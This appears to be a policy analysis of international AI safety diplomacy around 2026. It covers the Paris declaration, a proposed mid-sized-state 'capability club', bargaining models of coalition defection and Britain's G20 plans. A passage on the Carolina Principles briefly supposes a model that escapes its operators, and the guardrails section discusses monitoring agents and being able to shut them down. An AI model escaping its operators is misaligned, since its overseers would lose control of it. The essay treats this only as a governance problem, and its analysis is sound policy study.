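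The leaders' wording was softer than the newspaper's report that they urged binding safety measures. They asked companies to develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, but only a government can make a test mandatory for every company, and no signatory promised to do so. Their most ambitious proposal had the weakest wording. They asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

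Emmanuel Macron, the French president, brought together fewer governments but included developers in the Paris declaration of 9 November, also known as the Paris Call. Reports differ on who signed it. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* described the initiative as led by France and named Japan among the first governments to endorse it. The official list in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), last updated that evening, includes France but not Japan. The other five governments listed are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, all of which had also joined the September call. The declaration is open to new signatories, so more may have joined since.

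The confusion may come from the list of participants. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the leaders of Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone and the US treasury secretary took part in the meeting. None of their governments is on the Canadian list. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Burnham joined remotely and offered AISI's expertise, and that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could monitor models in different ways.

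Ten companies and four civil-society groups signed. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google's absence is awkward for Britain, where Google DeepMind is based.

| Subject | September call | Paris declaration |
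|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Governments should share reports of serious incidents | Signatories will strengthen early warnings and reporting, and study a dedicated mechanism for cooperation |
| Testing | Companies should have mandatory tests before release | Developers will help qualified independent experts to evaluate their models |
| Common standards | Governments should develop and coordinate them | Signatories will create a common evaluation framework and publish non-sensitive results in a standard format |
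| Verification | UN members should explore an institution that could enable it | The French copy calls for urgent results, but the Canadian copy omits the word |
| Dangerous capabilities | The institution would convene states when models cross thresholds | Developers will have ways to shut models down |
| Liability | Nothing | Governments will clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including across borders |
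| Whistleblowers | Nothing | Governments plan secure and confidential channels |

Neither text is legally binding. The Dutch government classifies the Paris text as a "diplomatic statement" (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026), and Libnanews found no timetable or sanctions in the French announcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the content, but that voluntary promises by AI companies had failed before because no regulator followed them up.

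The Paris signatories promised "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities", but a developer can keep this promise without changing anything where no authority has set or recognised such standards. AISI does not want to mandate any, and the EU has no harmonised standard for general-purpose models yet.

The French and Canadian versions also differ on verification, and the difference is worth clearing up. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification" as the priorities that need immediate results. The Canadian version omits verification. This could be an editing mistake, but a government that wants inspections later would prefer the French wording.

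The Paris text is still more useful to a negotiator than the September call. Two leading American developers have now publicly accepted independent evaluation and shutdown mechanisms, so they would find it harder to argue that a binding clause on either measure was unworkable. It is less clear that Macron had to settle for fewer governments to get this text. He invited only a few, and more might have signed if he had asked them.

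### The capability club

The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, wants mid-sized states to build AI together and leave most of the rule-making for later. ECFR's *Capability club*, written before India's AI summit in February 2026, suggests a group of the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. ECFR thinks a country that gets its models through a special relationship with a superpower exposes itself to coercion, and that no member could afford to catch up with the leaders alone.

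The club would start with joint research into cheaper or different ways of making capable AI, such as systems that learn to act in the physical world. Members would also share computing power. The EU plans to spend €20 billion on "gigafactories", which are data centres for up to 100,000 advanced chips. Other members would pay to use them and give access to their own facilities, such as Britain's AI Research Resource, in return. Finally, the club would offer its AI to poorer countries as an alternative to American and Chinese products.

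In November 2025 the Paris Peace Forum (2025) endorsed a similar proposal, a blueprint for pooling computing infrastructure, data and talent by Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and several European institutes. France and Germany have gone further than most, with a joint initiative to fund new approaches to frontier AI and a partnership on AI security and development announced in July (MLex, *Franco-German AI security and development partnership announced*, 2026).

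The main difficulty is scale. If the chips were twice as powerful as H100s, five sites with 100,000 chips each would equal 5 per cent of the computing capacity the world had in May 2026. But world capacity has been growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, so if the sites took a year to build, they would add only about 1.5 per cent to the capacity that existed by then. A research breakthrough could make up for some of this, but ECFR itself expects that new methods would still need a lot of computing power, so an American company could copy a published breakthrough and run it on far more chips. The club would also probably buy most of its chips from Nvidia, which needs American permission to export them.

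Members would have to agree on who uses the shared machines when everyone wants them at once. They may also be tempted to spend at home instead. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called for coalitions of like-minded countries in a speech at Chatham House, but his government has also announced a C$1.6 billion investment in Cohere. That may be sensible for Canada, but it leaves less money for a common project.

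A smaller version would still be worth having. Shared computing power could run open-weight models for hospitals and tax offices, and give testing institutes their own machines. Members would then be better off if they reached no deal, without having to match frontier American models.

ECFR would postpone governance because it thinks most mid-sized states care more about innovation, citing Japan and India as examples. Seven months later, twenty countries signed the September call, so interest in governance was wider than ECFR's view suggests, although Japan and India did not sign. If the club waits until it has a successful laboratory, its members will have a reason to oppose rules that slow the laboratory down. They could avoid some of this opposition by requiring independent tests of the club's own models from the start, before there is a laboratory to lobby against the tests.

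### What a bloc gains in a vote

A simple voting model shows when states benefit from acting together. In 1954 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik proposed a way to measure each party's power over a collective decision. They considered every order in which the parties could join an agreement one at a time. In each order, the party whose arrival completes the agreement is pivotal. A party's Shapley-Shubik index is the share of orders in which it is pivotal.

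Suppose an agreement needs both superpowers and any one of three mid-sized states. The five parties can arrive in 120 orders. A mid-sized state is pivotal only if it arrives third, after both superpowers. The superpowers can arrive in two orders, and so can the other two mid-sized states, so each mid-sized state is pivotal in 4 of the 120 orders. Its index is therefore 1/30, and the three mid-sized states together have 1/10.

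If the three mid-sized states act as a single bloc and the agreement needs the bloc's consent, there are three parties, the bloc and the two superpowers, and all must agree. The last to join is pivotal, and each is equally likely to be last, so each has 1/3 of the power. The bloc has more than three times the combined power its members had separately, because the superpowers can no longer pick the member that asks for least.

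| Rule | Each superpower | Each mid-sized state | The three together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both superpowers and any one of the three | 9/20 | 1/30 | 1/10 |
| The same, but two of the three form a bloc | 5/12 | 1/24 inside the bloc, 1/12 outside | 1/6 |
| All three form a bloc whose consent the agreement needs | 1/3 | 1/9, if they share equally | 1/3 |
| The agreement needs each of the three separately | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 |
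| The superpowers can agree alone | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

When only two states join forces, the one outside gains most. Its index rises from 1/30 to 1/12, twice that of each member of the pair, because it is the superpowers' only alternative to the pair. A government may therefore encourage its neighbours to unite while staying available to the superpowers itself. It would gain even more by joining if the full bloc gave it an equal share, but it would have to trust the others to do so.

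Acting as one bloc can also reduce members' power. If each of the three holds something the agreement can't do without, they have 3/5 of the power between them when they act separately, but only 1/3 as a bloc. Customers are usually substitutes for one another, so they gain from combining, but suppliers of different chokepoints each have a veto already. The Netherlands would need partners mainly to share the losses from using its power. The index leaves out both those losses and the greater risk that one of several separate vetoes stops the deal.

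The last row fits limits on AI development best. Washington and Beijing could agree to limit training without asking anyone else, and a bloc of any size would then have no formal power over the terms. It would have some only if the superpowers needed its machines or its help with inspections, or wanted it to keep their competitors' models off its markets. The index also treats every order in which states could join as equally likely, which overstates the power of mid-sized states when one superpower does not want to join.

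### How a private offer breaks the group

A bloc with more power in the model can still break up, because the superpowers can offer a member benefits for leaving. Suppose three states refuse to buy from American developers until all three get a lasting promise of access for their testers. The US government privately offers one of them faster access than the others would get, and perhaps lower tariffs. The table shows what a state with such an offer would receive, in invented units of value.

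| | Both others stay | One other leaves | Both others leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| It leaves and takes the offer | 8 | 4 | 3 |

Leaving is worth 2 units more whatever the others do. If all three states have offers and each leaves for this reason, each ends up with 3 units instead of 6. The offer is worth 4 units to a state that takes it. Without it, leaving would bring only 4, 0 or −1 units, depending on what the others do, and the group would stay together. The US government can benefit by winning over just one state, because the remaining two then get 2 units each and may as well settle.

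The US government used a similar tactic against the International Criminal Court, which began work in 2002. It asked countries one by one to promise not to hand Americans over to the court, and it threatened to cut off military aid to many of the court's members if they refused. About a hundred countries signed. Romania was the first, in August 2002, but it never ratified the agreement. It was applying to join the EU, which objected to the agreement, and ratifying it could have hurt Romania's application.

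### Paying members, punishing leavers and moving in stages

Shared compensation works if only one member has an offer. The other two could each pay it 1.25 units to stay, bringing its total to 8.5, more than the 8 it would get by leaving. The payers would keep 4.75 each, compared with only 2 if it left. But if all three have offers, each needs more than 8 units to stay, or more than 24 in total, and the group has only 18. Compensation also gives members a reason to invent offers, so the group would need to see the terms in writing.

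A penalty of 3 units for leaving would reduce the second row of the table to 5, 1 and 0, so staying would be better in every column. The US government could then add another 2 units to its offer and win the member back, and it has more to spend than any mid-sized state. The other members would also have to impose the penalty. A trade penalty would hurt their own companies and a friend they might need again next year. Severe penalties may also discourage states from joining.

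Withholding a benefit is easier than imposing a fine. If a club shares computing power, test results and confidential incident reports only with members, a state that leaves loses access at once. This may be the best bargaining argument for ECFR's club, even if the club never produces a frontier model. The benefits would have to be valuable enough that members would not want to lose them. For Britain, they would also have to compete with early access to American models, which Washington can offer privately while giving up very little.

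Members can also commit in stages. They could begin by exchanging incident reports, which is useful even if several members drop out, and then accept one another's test results. Excluding a model from their markets would come last, after they had seen who kept the earlier promises. The risk is that the US government uses this time to make its offers.

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, combined all of these methods. It could take effect only after at least eleven countries, accounting for at least two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. Members had to stop buying the chemicals from non-members. In 1990 they tightened the limits and created a fund to help poorer countries comply, and China and India joined within two years. But the protocol had two advantages that a coalition on frontier AI lacks. The US government supported it from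 the beginning, and chemical companies were close to having substitutes to sell.

### Would the Conjecture and ControlAI coalition hold?

Conjecture and ControlAI's proposed ban on superintelligence is much more ambitious than either of the 2026 texts, and members would have much more to gain by defecting from it. The ban is a staged commitment that would take effect only once its members had 20 per cent of the world's output and 20 per cent of its population. The twenty countries behind the September call have roughly 15 per cent of output but only 6 per cent of population. Adding Britain, France and Japan would raise those shares to about a quarter of output and 9 per cent of population. Adding India as well would raise the population share to about 27 per cent.

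So the condition protects the early members but makes India's signature almost essential. The US government could stop the agreement from taking effect by persuading India alone to stay out, unless several other populous countries joined in its place. India could also ask for major concessions in return for signing, and the members would have to decide how much they could concede before the next hesitant government asked for the same.

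Supporters of the plan can answer that cheaper chips would not tempt a government whose leaders think superintelligence would leave the country powerless at best and kill everyone at worst. This is right for a country whose departure would wreck the coalition, but less so for one that expects the others to carry on without it. Suppose a government thinks a catastrophe would be fifty times as bad for it as the American offer is good. It should refuse the offer only if leaving would raise the chance of catastrophe by more than 2 percentage points. India's departure might do that, but Iceland's would not. India is the country whose fear would matter most, and it did not sign even the September call.

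The plan also relies on trade restrictions, which many of the likely members cannot impose by themselves. Eight of the twenty countries in the September call belong to the EU, which sets trade policy for its members. Finland, for example, could not restrict AI-related trade with the United States on its own, or punish Ireland for leaving the coalition. The EU would have to decide for all 27 members, including several that have signed nothing so far. Very heavy penalties for defectors would in theory make leaving less attractive, but each additional government involved in the decision makes it less likely that anyone would impose them.

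The entry condition is a good idea, but it would suit a smaller demand better. Governments could promise now to keep a frontier model off their markets if it fails a published test, and the promise would take effect once members account for 30 per cent of the leading developers' sales. Britain could sign without facing the American developers alone, and no member would have to give up every American model. The US government would still try to get individual members to leave, but it would have to offer each of them more than access to one model that had just failed a safety test.

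## Choosing the forum and using the chair

A coalition's choice of forum determines which governments can block its demands. Burnham has chosen the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, hosting the summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November. Its members are 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, and they produce 85 per cent of the world's output, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). A joint text needs the consent of all 21, including the United States, China and Russia.

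| Forum | Who must consent | Who writes the first draft | Recent speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | A majority, though members usually seek consensus | Diplomats from two member states | Almost two years from promising a dialogue on AI to holding it |
| G7 | All seven countries | The chair | Five months for the Hiroshima code in 2023 |
| G20 | All 21 members | The chair | One leaders' text a year |
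| AI summits | Only those who sign | The host | Summits six to twelve months apart |
| Network of testing institutes | Its ten members | Technical staff, with Britain as coordinator | 20 months from launch to first guidance |
| US–China dialogue | Both governments | Both governments | Two months from announcement to first reported understanding |

Declarations from these forums have no legal force. The UN Security Council can bind every country, but the United States and China each have a veto there. Governments can also write a treaty wherever they like, and it binds those that ratify it.

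The UN includes the most countries and is among the slowest forums. Governments promised a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2024 and held the first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The UN suits poorer countries that have no seat elsewhere, but it would probably not produce a testing rule until several more generations of models are released.

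The G7 is faster because its members are few and mostly friendly, but its attention to frontier AI depends heavily on the chair. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, complained that leaders had mostly left the subject out of that year's summit in Canada. France brought it back in 2026, and Brookings reports that the leaders discussed sharing information about incidents. The United States chairs the G7 in 2027 under the usual rotation, so Britain would have to ask Trump to put its proposals on the agenda.

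The network of testing institutes is better placed to agree on how to test a model. Britain became its coordinator in December 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. But China is not a member, and testers can't decide what should happen to a model that fails.

Britain could therefore use a different forum for each demand. The network could write test methods, a coalition could decide which of the models that fail testing to keep off its markets, and only the United States and China could agree on limits to development. The G20's advantage is that both countries belong to it and Britain chooses next year's agenda.

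### What a chair controls

The political scientist Jonas Tallberg argued in "The Power of the Chair" (2010) that chairs can shift an outcome towards their own preferences because they control procedure and hear each party's private position. The American presidency of the G20 shows how much a chair can control. Trump announced an agenda of cutting regulation, making energy affordable and pioneering new technologies, and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he wanted a "concentrated group" after years of expansion (TRT World's *Trump announces Miami will host 2026 G20 summit*, 2025). The administration also invited Poland and shut South Africa, a member, out of every meeting (Martí Noticias' *Estados Unidos excluye a Sudáfrica del G20 y redefine prioridades globales*, 2025).

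Writing the first draft can be worth more than either of these. Suppose governments rank possible texts by strength from 0 (no text) to 10. Britain wants an 8 and the United States would prefer a 2. Washington would still accept a 4, because 4 is no further from 2 than 0 is. Britain therefore gets a 4 if it can present that text and refuse all changes, but if Washington can amend the draft, it can pull the text down towards 2. This advantage, which Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal described in 1978, disappears if the other side prefers no text.

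G20 negotiators, known as sherpas, argue over drafts line by line, so a chair can rarely refuse all changes. It has the best chance of doing so just before leaders arrive, when reopening one paragraph could reopen the others. The chair can also call extra meetings, which gives it more useful control over timing. Saudi Arabia, as chair, held an emergency G20 summit by video in March 2020 as Covid spread.

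A chair can't make other members agree to a text. In September 2026 China agreed to only part of the G20 finance ministers' statement because it objected to language on trade imbalances and debt, according to MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026). The G20 foreign ministers met in Atlanta in October but didn't agree on a joint text, so the United States issued a chair's statement, which the host writes alone and which commits nobody else (The Rio Times' *G20 Heads to Miami Without a Consensus*).

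Russia could cause Burnham the same trouble. He has said that British sanctions prevent Vladimir Putin from coming to Manchester, while acknowledging that the G20 decides the guest list (Hornung, 2026, *Burnham*). Russia would still be part of the negotiations if Putin were kept out of the country, and it could refuse to approve an AI text in order to embarrass its host.

### Bletchley in 2023

Britain's best result as a host came at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, invited China despite objections from some members of his own party, including his predecessor Liz Truss. China sent a vice-minister, Wu Zhaohui, and signed the Bletchley Declaration with 27 other countries and the EU. BusinessLive (2023) reported that Britain published the text on the opening day, which means officials had settled it before the ministers met.

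The signatories agreed that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They encouraged developers to be transparent about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, and promised to cooperate on research. The agreement required no concessions from them. The American government was also already taking a similar approach, since President Joe Biden had signed an executive order on AI two days earlier.

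Sunak used invitations again on the second day, when a smaller group of governments and companies, without China, discussed testing before release. This let Britain have a broad declaration with China and a more specific plan among countries that trusted one another, but it left China out of the plan that mattered more for safety. At the next summit, in Seoul, China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign their statement.

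The most durable results of Bletchley were those Britain could pay for and run itself. Britain launched AISI during the summit, with the United States and Singapore as partners, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. It also brought together more than 100 experts to write the International AI Safety Report, with an advisory panel nominated by over thirty governments, according to Cavanaugh and Singer. Britain thus gained a testing body that developers use and a scientific summary that other governments had helped to shape. The summit declaration made both easier to start, but Sunak could have founded AISI even if China hadn't signed it.

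### Paris in 2025

France hosted the February 2025 summit and chose a broader subject. About sixty governments, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States refused to sign, and its vice-president, JD Vance, warned against paralysing the technology with regulation, according to The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026).

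Britain also refused to sign. The government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. It denied following Washington, though many people suspected it was. Both explanations could be true, because the text was vague and signing it would have separated Britain from a new American administration for little gain.

As a guest in Paris, Britain had little influence over the subject and could only sign or stay out. The change of American president mattered more than the change of host. A British chair in 2025 would probably have written more about safety, but it would still have needed Vance's signature. Britain rejected the Paris text for lack of clarity, and that is a fair test of the Manchester Compact, since Burnham can hardly ask Trump to sign something less clear.

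### Two speeches at the UN

Trump addressed the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, a few hours before Burnham did. LBC reported that he rejected any "globalist scheme of control" and said the United States would encourage superintelligence, his administration's name for AI, and watch it through the Department of Justice.

Burnham then offered Britain as an honest broker. He listed its ties with the United States, the EU, China, India and Brazil, its seat on the UN Security Council and its membership of the Commonwealth. He promised to put AI "at the heart of the UK's G20 presidency" (NDTV, 2026) and to work towards a single set of global principles and standards.

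The two positions overlap slightly. Trump rejected control but said nothing against sharing information, while Burnham asked for transparency and access. Washington might accept a text limited to transparency and access. The words "global" and "standards" would make that less likely, because Trump can present almost any text containing them as the scheme he rejected.

Britain's problem had begun three weeks before the speeches. The Next Web reported that, according to a White House official, the United States would ask the G20 not to build new institutions for AI. On 2 September all the ministers at a G20 meeting in North Carolina endorsed American guidelines on emerging technology. Eastland's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* describes them as calling on governments to avoid new regulatory bodies. The published text, the G20's *The Carolina Principles for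 Emerging Technologies* (2026), is milder. In it, ministers prefer to use existing regulators and "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", but they don't rule out a new body.

Leaders are due to adopt the principles in Miami, so Britain will probably begin its presidency by signing a text that Washington can quote against the Compact. Burnham can quote it too, because the ministers supported international standards based on results and accepted new rules for problems that existing laws can't handle. A model that escapes its operators is a good candidate for such a problem, since no health or transport regulator is responsible for dealing with it. In an accompanying statement, the G20 ministers also encouraged members to "advance measurement science for AI", which is close to what AISI does.

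### The four guardrails

On 30 November Burnham told MPs what the Compact should contain. 10 Downing Street lists four guardrails, some much closer than others to a negotiable demand.

- **Human control.** AI should do what people want, and they should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. This describes a result that nobody yet knows how to guarantee, so negotiators would have to turn it into duties such as monitoring agents and being able to shut them down.
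- **Transparency.** Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. This is the lowest of the five levels of demand, and it lacks a deadline and a definition of an incident.
- **Independent checks.** Outside experts should be able to examine how developers manage risks. It would become independent verification with consequences only if a bad result stopped a release.
- **Public benefit.** AI should serve science and medicine and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Almost any government could sign this, which may be why it is there.

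None of the guardrails limits development, and they at best imply testing before release. Enikos, retelling Politico's reporting, cites one person who said Burnham's team was still working on the four principles the weekend before the hearing. Officials close to Burnham say he had thought seriously about the subject and that a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry had increased his sense of urgency.

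A Labour MP told Politico that Britain's approach was a mess and that neither Beijing nor Washington knew what Britain wanted. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who chairs a parliamentary group on AI, thinks the principles need a great deal more work. Some vagueness is sensible at this stage, because a detailed draft gives opponents something to reject before Britain has found any supporters. But vagueness also lets governments support the Compact while expecting different things from it, and they will discover the differences when drafting starts.

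### From Miami to Manchester

Burnham has said he will outline his ideas at the Miami summit, due on 14 and 15 December, according to The National. British officials expect him to be able to speak about AI in public and plan to promote the guardrails in private. But Enikos reports that the Americans have scheduled no separate session on technology and that the war in Ukraine is likely to dominate.

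Jonathan Black, a former British sherpa, expects detailed talks only in 2027. He told Politico that sherpas tend to shape the outline of an agreement at their first meetings, in December or January, and again in March. The leaders would then sign the agreement in November.

Government officials describe a two-stage plan. Britain would first seek agreement on technical standards that AI companies could largely supervise themselves. Many of these standards already exist in some form. AISI's proposals, due before Miami, are part of this stage. Britain would later seek a formal agreement on regulation, which the officials expect the United States, China or both to resist.

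Starting with standards makes sense because Washington can accept a method without accepting a regulator. But Andrew Strait, who led AISI's work on societal resilience until August, thinks fully formed standards would take years to develop. Everyone may also be satisfied with standards that companies supervise themselves, which is another reason for the first text to set a date for the second stage. South Korea is due to chair the G20 in 2028 and has its own AI law, so it would be a natural partner for finishing the work.

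The calendar also conflicts with Burnham's warning that November 2027 would be too late to agree safeguards. The Manchester summit starts 347 days after the Miami one ends. He could use the chair's control of timing to ask for an agreement on incident reports in the spring, at a meeting of ministers or by video. If Washington refused, he would know by the summer and could take the proposal to a smaller group.

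One senior official told Politico that Britain needed something like a coalition of the willing. Such a coalition would remove the vetoes, but it would not be a G20 agreement. A halfway option is for the other G20 leaders to proceed despite an objection, as they did in Johannesburg in November 2025 when they adopted a declaration that the United States opposed (PTI, *Solidarity, equality and sustainability key pillars of inclusive growth, says G20 Declaration*). The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* counted the declaration's passages on AI as a sign of growing agreement. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for a "global compact on AI" at that summit (Bhaumik, *PM Modi goes against Donald Trump's stand, seeks global governance for AI*).

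Burnham could get a declaration this way too, perhaps with India's help. But it would leave out the United States, whose government can stop American developers from cooperating. The Johannesburg declaration did not prevent Washington from writing the opposite approach into the G20's work a few months later.

### What Gordon Brown obtained in 2009

Burnham has compared his plan with Britain's response to the financial crisis, when it "brought together the world's leading economies" (quoted in The Business Times). Gordon Brown hosted the G20 in London on 2 April 2009, four and a half months after its leaders first met in Washington. The leaders pledged $1.1 trillion, made up of $500 billion in new lending resources for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), $250 billion in reserve assets that the IMF would create, $250 billion to finance trade and $100 billion in lending by development banks.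 They also turned a small group of regulators into the Financial Stability Board, with more members and broader responsibilities.

The total makes Brown's achievement look larger than it was. Japan and the EU had each already promised the IMF about $100 billion. Brown also wanted governments to commit to more spending and tax cuts, but Germany and France resisted and he got no new commitment. When France and China argued over whether to endorse a list of tax havens, Barack Obama found the compromise, which was that the leaders would only take note of the list. Brown still gave governments a deadline and a single figure to announce, which probably helped to calm markets.

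Much of what made the 2009 agreement possible is missing now. The American president wanted an agreement then, while Trump has spoken against one on AI. Banks had already failed and trade was collapsing, so leaders did not need a forecast to convince them. They could hand the work to the IMF, which had staff, rules and a way to lend the money, whereas the White House opposes creating anything similar for AI. Money is also easy to divide and count. If one country gives the IMF $10 billion less, another can give $10 billion more, but no country can make up for a developer that refuses to have its model examined.

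One of these differences is narrowing because the harm from AI is becoming more visible. Burnham told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to IBTimes UK. A bad enough attack could change American politics as quickly as the bank failures did.

Brown's summit also created the Financial Stability Board, which Burnham could ask to collect reports of AI incidents at banks. The board's chair told G20 finance ministers this autumn that cyber risk driven by AI was the most immediate threat to financial stability, The Next Web reported. Burnham's request would require no new institution, and finance ministries could defend it in Washington better than an AI ministry could. It would cover only part of the problem, because the board deals with banks and has no authority over AI developers.

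### How Washington and Beijing could bypass everyone else

The United States and China are already discussing some of what Britain wants. On 10 November Bessent said that the two governments would use their dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and had agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

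Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's call for coordination to keep AI under human control but does not mention a military agreement. Without a shared text, it is hard to tell how much the two sides settled. On the same day, Trump repeated his opposition to global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

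Trump's two positions are consistent if he objects mainly to other countries having a say. He could tell Burnham that the superpowers have already dealt with incidents and testing, and that the G20 need only welcome their agreement. The superpowers might define an incident in a way that suits their own developers and share reports only with each other. British hospitals would then depend on two foreign governments to pass on a warning.

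Mid-sized states have sometimes improved a text the superpowers wrote. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to a disarmament committee in Geneva. Italy objected to an unlimited term, and the final treaty had an initial term of 25 years. Mexico helped strengthen the articles on peaceful nuclear technology and disarmament. The superpowers made these changes because the treaty was pointless unless countries without nuclear weapons signed it. Superpowers don't need other countries' signatures to warn each other about AI incidents, so Britain would have less to bargain with.

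### What a broker can still offer

A broker is useful to two rivals when they can't easily make proposals to each other. It can write a draft that neither has to present as its own, and find out privately what each would accept. It can also supply evidence that both might believe, as the International AI Safety Report is meant to do.

Washington and Beijing have little need for such help at the moment. Trump and Xi have met three times this year and expect to meet again in Miami. Hornung reports that Burnham told The Economist that getting them to agree on supervising AI "feels challenging". China may also doubt that Britain is neutral. Britain belongs to the Five Eyes and Pax Silica, and Burnham called it America's closest ally in the same speech in which he offered to be an honest broker.

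This could change quickly. The trade truce between the US and China runs only until 10 January 2027, and they still disagree about AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the leaders stopped talking, officials would need another place to compare warnings about an AI incident, and an existing G20 working group would be easier to use than one Britain had to create during a dispute.

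Britain could start that group with a routine task, such as agreeing on a shared form for incident reports. Chinese and American testers could discuss the form without exchanging secrets. The group would also give other members a way to receive the warnings, which they would lose if the two superpowers discussed the subject only with each other.

### Signs that the chair is getting only wording

The G20 can't compel anyone, so even a successful Compact would be a set of promises. Several signs would show if Britain were collecting signatures without changing what anybody does.

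- Ministers talk about how many governments support the Compact and can't name a task that any of them must complete by a particular date.
- Each new draft has more qualifications. The 24 Carolina Principles contain "where appropriate" four times, and all three groups of them begin with "We aim to".
- Developers could comply without doing anything that they weren't already doing on the day they signed.
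- The White House accepts the text but won't promise in writing to leave AISI's access alone.
- The only follow-up is another meeting, and no organisation has the staff or the job to receive incident reports.
- British ministers give the negotiations as their reason for delaying a law at home.
- Officials begin to describe a chair's statement as a good result.

Most of these would be visible by the sherpas' meeting in March 2027. If the outline has no deadlines by then, Burnham will have about eight months to add them or take the stronger clauses to a smaller group.

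## Withstanding retaliation

If Burnham takes the stronger clauses to a smaller group, the United States can respond outside the AI talks by raising tariffs on British goods, suspending technology deals, sharing less intelligence, or stopping developers from supplying models and chips. Since 2025 the Trump administration has used or threatened each of these measures against friendly countries.

### How a trade threat can cancel an advantage on AI

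An example with invented numbers shows how issue linkage can hurt the weaker party. Suppose Britain wants a written promise that AISI can test new American models. The promise is worth 4 units to Britain and would leave Washington 1 unit worse off. In talks about AI alone, Britain could withhold help worth 3 units to Washington, so Washington should agree.

Washington then threatens a tariff that would cost Britain 12 units. If Britain persists, it will get either the promise or the tariff, so it should persist only if it thinks the chance of the tariff is below one in four. Its position on AI is as strong as before, but it may now have to drop the request.

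The tariff would also hurt American consumers by, say, 2 units. If only Britain were asking, Washington would lose less by granting the promise (1 unit) than by imposing the tariff. But if ten other governments would then ask for the same promise, Washington would lose 11 units in total by giving in, and its threat becomes believable. Britain therefore has some reason to ask quietly, and for things that few other countries could request.

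### What happened to the technology deal

Britain and the United States signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a non-binding memorandum on nuclear energy, quantum technology and AI, during Trump's state visit in September 2025. It included joint research and shared standards. Companies announced £31 billion of investment alongside it, according to *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026).

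Washington suspended the deal that December over a trade dispute that had little to do with AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Britain first had to make "substantial progress" in trade talks, according to TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal*. The United States wanted Britain to relax its rules on food and industrial goods. Britain had agreed to let in 13,000 tonnes of American beef a year without tariffs, but not to accept American food standards, according to Financial Times reporting in Liberal.gr's *Financial Times*.

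The deal has only partly resumed. In February 2026 officials began discussing nuclear technology and a joint summit on fusion, according to CNA's *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports*. The Financial Times, as relayed by RIA Novosti, reported that the AI and quantum parts were still stalled then. In late October Kirkwood still described the revival as partial. The two governments had not settled their differences over Britain's digital tax and online safety rules, and companies had abandoned some of the promised investment.

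Nuclear energy may have come first because American companies had reactors to sell. One project would put reactors designed by X-energy in Hartlepool. The two governments also announced their defence AI partnership in September, so Washington was not freezing all cooperation. Washington could suspend the technology deal without breaking any obligation, and the same would be true of a non-binding promise about AISI's access.

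### Digital taxes in Canada and Britain

A digital services tax is a levy on what large technology companies earn from a country's users. Canada's was 3 per cent, and the first payments, covering several years, were due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June Trump broke off trade talks because of the tax. Two days later Canada announced that it would stop collecting the tax and repeal it. The talks resumed, but on 1 August Trump still raised the tariff on many Canadian goods from 25 to 35 per cent, and in October he broke off talks again over a television advertisement by the province of Ontario.

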